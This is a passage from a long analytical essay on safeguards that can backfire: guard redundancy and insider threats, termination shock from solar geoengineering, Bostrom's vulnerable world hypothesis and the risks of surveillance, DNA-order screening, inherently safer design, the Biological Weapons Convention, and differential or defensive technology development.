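| Guards | Attack succeeds if no guard is a traitor | If one traitor is enough | If it takes two traitors |
|---|---|---|---|
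| 1 | 25% | 26% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 18% | 2% |

Each new guard removes three-quarters of the remaining risk from outsiders, so the benefit of adding another soon becomes tiny. But each guard also raises the risk of a traitor by almost a full percentage point. If one traitor is enough to defeat the security, the total risk is lowest with four guards and is higher with ten than with two.

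The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 percent chance that a guard is a traitor, which is probably too high for a well-vetted force. If one guard in 10,000 is a traitor, the best number of guards is seven, and even 20 guards leave a risk of only 0.2 percent.

Guards sometimes turn on the people or places they protect. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes the 1984 assassination of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. Officials had strengthened security at her home after death threats, and one of the two guards who killed her was a recent addition. In one database, guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites. That figure does not show how likely a guard is to steal, because it does not count the guards who stole nothing.

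Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, had earlier replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that guards are not independent machines, but thought a larger force could also make each guard more effective. Some American guards had said they would run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if they had a chance of winning. A larger force also allows a rule that nobody performs a critical task alone, which is why the fourth column of the table looks so much better than the third.

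Bunn also showed that Sagan's figures for shirking depended heavily on how each guard's effectiveness was assumed to fall as the force grew. Sagan started with one guard who was 75 percent effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness for each guard added. Under that assumption, the force does best with two guards, who stop about 84 percent of attacks, while six guards stop none. If each addition instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force does best with five guards, who stop about 92 percent, and the figure declines only slowly as more are added. Nobody had measured which assumption is closer to the truth. Bunn suggested finding out from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already carry out.

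*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation that supported Sagan's warning about traitors and found that shirking made the problem worse. However, the model assumed that traitors become more common when managers hire more guards than they can supervise, so it shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent but not that real guard forces behave this way.

Reliability engineers also objected to Sagan's emphasis. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argued that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy, and used jet engines to illustrate how failures can spread from one component to another or come from a shared external cause. Engineers can reduce both problems, for instance by putting a wall between two engines or using different designs. Independent backups usually help, and the first one or two help most. Sagan's argument is strongest for larger numbers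 of backups and for backups that can do active damage, such as armed guards, which are much more dangerous than a spare computer that stays switched off.

### Cooling the planet without removing the cause

A safeguard can also do harm when it stops. The best-known example is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form fine droplets, or aerosols, that reflect some sunlight into space. Volcanoes have shown that the method works. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius, but the effect had mostly disappeared within three years.

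Aerosols last only a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the spraying stopped, the droplets would fall out, and most of the warming they had prevented would occur within a decade or two. Climate scientists call this termination shock. In a 2025 report, the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, warned that suddenly ending a large programme could raise the global temperature by 1 to 2°C within a couple of decades. Farmers, cities and wildlife would have much less time to adapt than if the same warming happened gradually.

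The size of the shock depends on emissions while the aerosols are in use. Suppose greenhouse gases would otherwise warm the world by 0.2°C per decade, and governments use aerosols to hold the temperature steady. The table shows how much warming the aerosols would hide after different periods.

| Years of spraying | Emissions continue | Emissions reach net zero after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2°C | 0.2°C |
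| 50 | 1.0°C | 0.4°C |
| 100 | 2.0°C | 0.4°C |

For simplicity, the third column assumes that emissions stay constant until they stop. Reaching net zero keeps the hidden warming from growing but does not remove it. Governments would still have to spray for centuries, remove carbon dioxide from the air, or reduce the spraying slowly and accept the warming.

### The double catastrophe

In 2013 Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe". They reasoned that every government would have a strong motive to keep spraying because stopping would be dangerous, so the spraying would probably stop only if something like a nuclear war or a severe pandemic destroyed their ability to continue. Rapid warming would then hit survivors already short of food, medicine and working institutions. They considered human extinction the worst plausible outcome.

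They argued that the decision to spray depends on whether a global catastrophe is more likely from this sequence or from climate change alone. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a disaster halts the spraying this century, and a 10 percent chance that the resulting sudden warming turns a recoverable disaster into a permanent collapse. Spraying then adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of permanent collapse, so by this measure it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from climate change by more than that. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities. The effect of the warming is especially uncertain after a nuclear war, because smoke from burning cities could cool the planet for years before the hidden warming appeared.

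Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that other writers had studied the damage from termination shock without asking how likely it was. A shock would occur only if the aerosols were offsetting a lot of warming and the spraying stopped for more than a few months. A terrorist attack on one airfield would not cause one, because the remaining droplets would last long enough for governments to repair the damage. Spraying would also be cheap enough for several countries to take over from one that stopped. Parker and Irvine thought that spare equipment and an agreement among a few powerful countries would protect the system against all but the most extreme catastrophes.

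Keeping spare aircraft in several countries is a good safeguard against accidents, local attacks and the withdrawal of a single country, but Baum and his colleagues were writing about extreme catastrophes. Like the three computers, the spare aircraft help if their failures are independent, but a collapse of the world economy could ground them all.

Political support is also less certain than Parker and Irvine's argument requires. In 2025, for example, Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to alter the weather, the temperature or the sunlight. A single state could not stop a programme run by several countries, but the agreement might weaken if one of the leading governments turned against it in a similar way. Parker and Irvine could fairly reply that the other countries would still have good reason to avoid the shock.

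### The shipping-fuel rule of 2020

The shipping industry has carried out a rough version of this experiment by accident. Heavy fuel oil contains sulphur, and its exhaust forms particles that reflect sunlight and brighten low clouds. On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, lowered the limit on sulphur in most ships' fuel from 3.5 percent to 0.5 percent. Ships' sulphur emissions fell by roughly three-quarters or more, which removed part of their cooling effect.

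Scientists disagree about how much warming this caused. In 2024, Masaru Yoshioka and colleagues estimated that it would add about 0.04°C over the next few decades, or about two years of warming at the rate in the table. Tianle Yuan and colleagues estimated about 0.16°C that same year, using a simple formula rather than a full climate model. They called the change an "inadvertent geoengineering termination shock." In 2025, James Hansen and colleagues estimated about 0.2°C. They relied on satellite data showing that the Earth was absorbing more sunlight, but cloud changes with other causes could explain part of that increase. Another 2025 study, led by Duncan Watson-Parris, found that the effect on surface temperature was too small to distinguish from natural variation.

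The lower estimates of the warming have more support from climate models, and on those estimates the rule was clearly worth having. A 2018 study led by Mikhail Sofiev calculated that ship pollution would kill about 400,000 people a year without the rule, and that the rule would prevent about a third of those deaths. If Hansen is right, the rule causes much more warming, but keeping the sulphur would still have caused more than 100,000 additional deaths a year. The rule also leads to water pollution, because it lets ships keep burning the old fuel if they wash the sulphur out of their exhaust, and many of them discharge the dirty water into the sea.

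Shipping is only a partial test of termination shock, because the particles masked little warming, they stayed in the lower atmosphere for days rather than a year or more, and the industry knew about the change years in advance. The experience supports Parker and Irvine's point that ending a small programme would be manageable, but it provides little evidence about ending one that masked a full degree of warming.

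Other air pollution masks more warming. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the total cooling from human-made aerosols at 0 to 0.8°C. In 2025 Bjørn Samset and colleagues estimated that cleaner air in East Asia, mainly in China, had unmasked about 0.07°C of warming since around 2010. People therefore already depend to some extent on accidental geoengineering, but they are right to end it because the same particles damage their lungs.

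### What happens if it stops

Anyone considering a safeguard that needs constant upkeep can ask what happens if it stops, and whether the underlying danger is growing in the meantime. Smallpox vaccination does well on both counts because it removed the virus from nature, so countries could end routine programmes by the 1980s without the disease coming back. The main drawback is that people born since then have no immunity if somebody releases the virus deliberately.

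Dutch flood defences increase the danger they protect against. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and pumps keep it dry. When peat dries out, it shrinks and rots, so the land sinks and needs more pumping. The Dutch have kept their land dry for centuries, which is some evidence that a rich and stable society can manage such dependence. But they have sometimes neglected their defences. In 1953 a storm broke through dykes that engineers had warned were too weak, and more than 1,800 people died.

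Stratospheric aerosols would be safest as a small, temporary supplement to falling emissions, with a limit on how much warming they could offset. The danger would be greatest if they replaced emissions cuts, because the warming that would follow a sudden stop would grow every year. A government that started with the limited plan could still gradually come to rely on aerosols instead of cutting emissions, since raising the dose would be cheaper in any given year than closing coal plants, and other people would bear the consequences of stopping.

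## Preventing misuse through surveillance and central control

A government that depends on aerosols may be unable to safely stop using them, while the people in charge of some other safeguards may not want to stop. If a weapon lets a small group kill millions, watching everyone may be the surest way to prevent an attack. But a government that can watch everyone can also find anyone who tries to remove it from power, so preventing one catastrophe this way may cause another.

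### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

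Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his scenario, a ban on nuclear physics would fail because employees would leak the secret and foreign scientists would discover it for themselves. Nobody could get rid of all the glass and metal either. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy many cities.

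The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
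- People have many different motives. Most are fairly selfish, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
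|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people gain from slightly harmful actions that add up | Global warming several times as severe as the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger and causes disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

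Types 2a and 2b are multipolar traps. On Type 0, Bostrom accepts that the chance of a physics experiment destroying the Earth is negligible if the calculations are right, but calculations can be wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, American scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 they predicted that a new hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of the bomb's yield and not in the earlier one about the atmosphere.

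He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks that nobody should be confident it is false.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals before they act, and establish global governance. He finds the first two useful but insufficient.

Ending all technological development would require people everywhere to stop inventing things, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Giving up particular technologies is more sensible. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bombs easier to build and would hardly reduce the price of nuclear power. Delay also gives people time to develop defences, but it does not help for long if the weapon is much easier to make than any protection against it.

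Changing people's motives does little against Type 1 because so few attackers are needed. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a weapon that has not been invented. Suppose the number is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000, and so on. Halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would then lower the risk by only about 8 percent, because 4,000 people would still be enough in most of the dangerous cases. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5 to 10 percent.

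He is more hopeful about rivalry between states, because only a few governments would have to become more peaceful. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For Type 2b, he guesses that at least half of all people would take a harmful action that saved them less than 1 percent of their income. Doubling their altruism would prevent disaster only when the gain was between 1 and 2 percent.

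Narrower measures also have gaps. Secrets leak, the materials may be sold in every hardware shop, and the threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die.

### Policing everyone and governing states

To illustrate preventive policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could be watched at any moment. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software flags suspicious activity to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom chose these Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

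Domestic surveillance cannot stop a government from launching a first strike, so the other requirement is global governance. Some authority would have to prevent wars between great powers and arms races in weapons of mass destruction. If one attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions, the authority would also have to make every state police its own people. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one superpower dominant enough to impose its rules in an emergency would meet the requirement, so the authority need not be a world parliament.

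Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning could come only hours or days ahead. Governments could therefore build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which anyone who later came to power could use. He adds that building the system carefully in calm times might still reduce the risk of tyranny, if the alternative is a reckless project begun in a panic.

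He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority crush unpopular ways of life, and that people who know they are being recorded may stop saying anything controversial. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Stronger control at home could make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

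Bostrom argues that the hypothesis is one reason in favour of the measures, but leaves others to judge whether they would be desirable overall. He does not recommend the Panopticon, and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks on staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of key equipment. He deliberately says very little about the drawbacks, so his paper cannot show that the protection would be worth the risk.

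### A tyranny that lasts

Surveillance and central control risk creating a tyranny that nobody can end. *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter by the American economist Bryan Caplan (2008) in a book that Bostrom co-edited, examines this risk. The history is mildly encouraging. In a preview of the chapter on the economics website Econlib, Caplan (2005) wrote that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

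Caplan gave two main reasons why such regimes weaken. Leaders die, and their successors may not share their zeal. People can also see that freer countries are richer, which makes even officials doubt the system. New technology and a world government could remove both weaknesses. Surveillance would help rulers find doubters and plotters early, and medicine that greatly extended life could delay succession. Under a world government there would be no freer country to envy or escape to, and no foreign army to intervene.

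In a passage he posted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In the chapter he lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remains. He called the 5 percent figure guesswork, and the others can hardly be more reliable, but the gap between them reflects how much he thinks the risk depends on having more than one government. He therefore warned that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could be making a greater risk more likely.

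East Germany provides some evidence on how much surveillance helps a regime. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and at least 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 people. Even with this surveillance, the government collapsed that year after mass protests, once it was clear that Soviet troops would not rescue it. But the Stasi needed many people to listen to tapes and write reports, and a regime can lose the loyalty of the people it relies on. Software could do much of that work, and Bostrom mentions a possible AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance. A tyranny with those tools would be much closer to lock-in than any in the past.

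The comparison between disaster and tyranny also depends on how long the harm lasts. A disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity would be worse than any war in history, but the survivors could probably rebuild. A thousand-year tyranny might do more harm in total, so even a small chance of one could outweigh a larger chance of a recoverable disaster. If the weapon could kill everyone, the case for control would be much stronger.

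### Schmachtenberger's third attractor

Schmachtenberger puts this dilemma at the centre of his work. He thinks civilisation is moving towards one of two bad outcomes, which he calls "attractors", a term from the study of dynamic systems for states that a system tends towards. In the first, rivals keep developing more powerful technology until it causes a catastrophe that nobody can control. In the second, some government or company gains enough power to prevent this and becomes oppressive. Trying to avoid either outcome can make the other more likely.

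He calls the alternative a "third attractor", a society that controls dangerous technology without concentrating power in a few hands. Existing societies must realistically be able to develop into it, and its incentives must keep it stable. He therefore wants to change the shared causes of risk, which he calls "generator functions", because a society with less reason to race would need less policing.

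Schmachtenberger says more about what the third attractor must achieve than about how it would work. He hopes that information technology can help large groups make better decisions, and points to new voting systems and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. In 2015 Taiwan held an online consultation about Uber, using software that grouped people by their opinions and highlighted statements with support in every group. The government drew on the results when it wrote new rules.

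That was a success, but it concerned taxis, and no participant was concealing a weapons programme. Schmachtenberger leaves open who would inspect a secret laboratory and what would happen to a nuclear power that refused. The third attractor is a useful test for proposals, because it rules out any that prevent catastrophe by creating an unaccountable authority, but with these questions open it is not yet a proposal itself.

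### Whether recipes for ruin exist

The dilemma depends on whether black balls exist. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the most worrying ones "recipes for ruin". These are simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage, though nobody knows of any today.

Nielsen thinks that people would probably not foresee a catastrophic technology. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer in the Second World War and an expert on explosives, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. The energy in a nuclear explosion is also surprisingly cheap. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT would cost about $50,000 as electricity, so the main obstacle to building a bomb is getting the scarce material.

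Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to light the sand might set the whole surface on fire. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows how a planet could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, but gives no reason to think that the Earth is.

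The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", is that people are extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes their destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He assumed this for most of his life and now doubts it. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because nobody can examine every possible technology. Nielsen suspects that people's answers depend on their training, though this wouldn't show which answer is right. Physicists and chemists, he suggests, have often seen simple rules produce shocking results, while economists have less feeling for what matter can do. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was indeed sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he warned against relying too much on governance.

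The historical record so far supports the sceptics. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed, and the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed just over a dozen people. Nielsen himself points out that violence has declined over the past four centuries, while technology has given individuals far more power. But the record covers only weapons that people have already invented, and a single recipe for ruin could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

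In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he predicts that people will probably discover such recipes one day, and sooner with the help of highly capable AI. He adds that a recipe's danger depends on its surroundings. For example, a germ that would devastate one population might do nothing to another that is already immune. He calls recipes "dominant" if they are extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings. The case for extreme control applies to these recipes, since better defences could deal with the others.

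### Whether surveillance would catch an attacker

Suppose a surveillance system watches 8 billion people, 8,000 of whom would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could. It detects 99 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for each attacker it catches, and miss 80 attackers. If each of those 80 could destroy a city, the result would still be horrific, and if any one of them could end civilisation, the system would have failed.

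Officers could clear most of the innocent people by looking more closely. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. But closer checks don't help find attackers the system missed. The case for watching everyone is strongest when a weapon is quick to make from ordinary materials, which is also when there is least to detect. Bostrom acknowledges that success depends on how long the preparations take and whether they look different from innocent behaviour.

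Surveillance also requires the people watching to understand what they see. Nielsen imagines a 19th-century general visiting the American atomic bomb project in 1945. The general could infer from the secrecy and scale that the project was important, but he would have no idea why anyone was spinning uranium in centrifuges. In the Second World War, German commanders could see Britain's radar towers but underestimated their importance, so they put too little effort into destroying them. Police watching an attacker with a new idea could likewise fail to recognize the danger.

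The staff of a security program can be dangerous too. If the FBI is right, a US Army biodefense researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters. A system that watched everyone would give its staff extraordinary power, so someone would have to watch them as well.

### Monitoring with limits

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could prevent catastrophes while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". Its guarantees would come partly from the mathematics of encryption and partly from older protections such as search warrants and the separation of powers. He has not worked out a full design, but he examines how companies that make DNA to order already screen for dangerous requests.

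Firms that produce roughly 80 percent of synthetic DNA belong to an international consortium. Its members check each customer and compare each order with a database of dangerous germs. The system is voluntary and still weak. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Nielsen regards screening as a race in which defenders have to learn faster than attackers. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. The team then helped produce a software update that caught most of them.

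Screening also gives the companies power over their customers. Members keep records of orders for at least eight years, and these could reveal a customer's research plans to a spy or a rival. A group called SecureDNA has built a prototype that addresses part of this problem. Nielsen describes three ideas behind such systems, some of which the prototype already uses:

1. The screening service checks an encrypted version of the order, so it never learns what the customer is making.
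2. The company keeps an encrypted record. If a new germ appears later, investigators can check for a match, and an independent authority can then unlock the record to identify the customer.
3. The list of dangerous sequences is itself encrypted, so that it cannot serve as a catalogue for attackers.

Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for surveillance in general, in which several independent bodies must all agree before anyone can see the data. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when a worse government took over. Encryption does not fully solve this problem, because a government that controls the courts and holds all the keys can change the rules. Giving some of the keys to bodies in other countries would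 make that harder, though few governments would agree to it.

A safer approach is to monitor a scarce ingredient and leave most people alone. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, so they do not need to monitor every physicist. Licensing and chip controls for AI use the same idea. This approach gives the authorities little power over ordinary life, but it fails if the weapon has no scarce ingredient, and it can be evaded. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid an enrichment programme from inspectors.

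A case for full surveillance should compare it with limited monitoring as well as with doing nothing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe this century, and that a lasting tyranny would be equally bad. Full surveillance cuts the chance of catastrophe by four-fifths but adds a 5 percent chance of tyranny, for a net gain of 3 percentage points. Limited monitoring cuts the chance of catastrophe only by half but adds just a 0.5 percent chance of tyranny, for a net gain of 4.5 points. These figures are invented, but they show how limited monitoring can be the better choice even if it prevents fewer catastrophes.

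### What the dilemma requires

People would have to choose between catastrophe and oppressive control only if the same weapon made mass destruction easy, no adequate defence against it were possible, and no accountable form of control could stop people from using it.

Nobody can rule out cheap weapons of mass destruction, and engineered germs are the most plausible kind. Vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air could limit a pandemic, but no comparable defence would save a city from a nuclear explosion.

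The claim that accountable control is impossible is the least certain of the three. The evidence for it comes mainly from organisations like the Stasi, whose purpose was to keep a government in power. Nielsen points out that most surveillance systems were designed with little outside oversight, so many obvious improvements remain untried. DNA screening suggests that monitoring can protect privacy in at least one industry. Protecting privacy would be much harder when monitoring for a weapon that anyone could make at home, because the system would have to be almost perfect if a single missed attacker could kill everyone. Nobody has shown that an authority with that much power would stay accountable.

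## What upstream measures can and cannot do

A successful upstream measure avoids the choice between catastrophe and oppressive control, because nobody needs to watch for misuse of a weapon that does not exist. Upstream measures include designing a hazard out of a product, agreeing not to build something, developing the protection before the danger, and making those who cause harm pay for it. Each has had some success but can also do harm.

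### Removing the hazard by design

In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded and killed 28 people. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, drew a lesson from such accidents in a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Engineers usually accepted the amount of dangerous material a process required and added alarms, valves and procedures to control it. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether the plant needed so much of the material, or any at all.

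Engineers now call this inherently safer design. Dennis Hendershot, writing for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), lists four strategies: use a less dangerous material, keep less of it, handle it in milder conditions (diluted or cooled, for instance), and remove unnecessary complexity. The idea is much older than the name. AIChE gives the example of people who build a village on high ground instead of behind dikes, which need maintenance and can break.

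The standard case is Bhopal, in India. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant and set off a violent reaction. About 40 tonnes of poisonous gas drifted over the city while people slept. The state government counted 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. The refrigeration unit that should have cooled the tank and the flare that should have burned escaping gas were out of service. The scrubber, which was meant to neutralise the gas, could not have handled so much.

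In a 2009 article quoted in Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety*, Kletz pointed out that MIC was an intermediate, neither a raw material nor the final product, and that the plant stored it for convenience. If workers had used the MIC as they made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Kletz wrote that many companies reduced or eliminated such stocks within a year of the disaster. But a West Virginia plant that Union Carbide owned at the time of the disaster kept storing MIC in bulk for about another 25 years, under several owners.

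Kletz did not want to ban large stocks of dangerous materials. He expected that alternatives would take time to develop and often prove impossible. Petrol, for example, is useful because it burns. Hendershot adds that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to particular hazards, and that reducing one hazard may increase another or create a new one.

An upstream measure may also move the hazard elsewhere. Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington's main sewage works switched from chlorine gas, which arrived in railway tank cars, to bleach. Its neighbours became much safer. But factories make bleach from chlorine, so people who live near those factories took on some of the risk, which Graham and Wiener call a risk transfer. This is a good exchange if one well-run factory in open country replaces dozens of tanks in cities. Smaller stocks can also shift risk to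 the roads, because a plant that cuts its stock from 50 tonnes to 5 but uses as much as before may need ten times as many deliveries. A company that looks only at its own site will miss the risk it has moved elsewhere.

### Agreeing not to build

People can also decide to do without a technology. Nielsen (2023) thinks they are quite good at this, even when the industry is very profitable, and gives asbestos and CFCs as examples in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. But those products were sold openly, and no army depended on them. Weapons are harder to give up because a government that secretly keeps them may gain an advantage over those that comply.

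The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty was possible partly because countries seemed to be giving up little by joining. President Nixon had given up American germ weapons in 1969, after advisers told him that such weapons added little for a country that had nuclear weapons.

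The Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. The Soviet programme that expanded after 1972 employed tens of thousands of people and worked largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

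The treaty thus gave Soviet officials another reason to lie about an outbreak among their own people. It also left the countries that complied without weapons that the Soviet Union had, but this mattered less because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

Even weak inspections might have helped. Suppose a yearly inspection has a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden programme. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one inspection finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The real figure would be lower, because a government that passes one inspection learns what to hide from the next. Inspectors also have a harder job with germ weapons than with nuclear ones, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and laboratory staff can destroy the evidence in hours.

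Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence programme. In 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance, but any such system would still need information from inside the laboratories.

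Inspections make cheating harder but not impossible. By 2023, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty.

A treaty between governments also has less effect on small groups. The experts surveyed for *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) thought that cheaper equipment and simpler methods were lowering the barriers to making biological weapons. The Convention obliges its members to outlaw germ weapons at home, but a group like Aum Shinrikyo would ignore the law. Still, no government today openly claims a right to have such weapons. A state that wants them must hide the work from its own scientists, any of whom might defect, and that probably keeps some governments from trying.

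### Changing the order of inventions

Even if nobody can permanently stop a dangerous technology, it may be possible to have protection against it ready before it arrives. Bostrom called this differential technological development. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a technology's effects depend partly on when it arrives and who develops it, and that funders can influence both.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues made the idea a principle for research policy in *Differential technology development* (2022). They advise governments to consider how technologies affect one another instead of judging each alone. A later version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), suggests delaying or stopping technologies that increase risk and favouring three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies, such as a lock on a weapon, make a dangerous technology less dangerous. Defensive technologies limit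 the damage, and substitutes do the same job with less risk.

Low-emission energy is the main precedent for upstream measures. Governments subsidised solar panels while they were still expensive, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, and panels became a realistic substitute for coal years earlier than they otherwise would have.

The total risk from a new weapon depends on how long it exists before there is a defence against it. Suppose a weapon will exist from 2040, a full defence will arrive in 2060, and the chance of a catastrophe in between is 1 percent a year. The total risk over those 20 years is about 18 percent. If the defence arrives in 2050, the risk falls to about 10 percent. Delaying the weapon until 2050 has the same effect, but every country that could build it would have to cooperate, whereas a single country or a charity can pay for the defence. But if work on the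 defence also brings the weapon forward by ten years, the exposure still lasts 20 years and the risk remains about 18 percent.

The approach requires people to predict what a technology will do and to have some control over its timing. *Risk-sensitive innovation* concludes that both are sometimes possible. The order in which technologies arrive can also determine whether one is dangerous. In Nielsen's example, an effective missile shield would have very different effects if it came before several countries had long-range missiles than if it came after.

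### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called d/acc in 2023. His update, *d/acc* (2025), expands the name to "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to build technology that favours defence over attack, and to do so without giving more power to a central authority.

Buterin thinks these aims support each other. When attack is easy, people live in constant danger or accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them, but they can govern themselves if defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. He objects to Bostrom's "freedom tag" because the people at the centre are often the source of the danger. This makes d/acc one of the more concrete proposals for avoiding both catastrophe and tyranny.

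He illustrates it with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Sewage tests have caught earlier outbreaks, most buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket devices that detect the virus. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months, without any authority tracking people or closing a city. The arithmetic is plausible. If each patient would normally infect four others, filters halve that to two, and 60 percent of patients then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8. Because this is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last.

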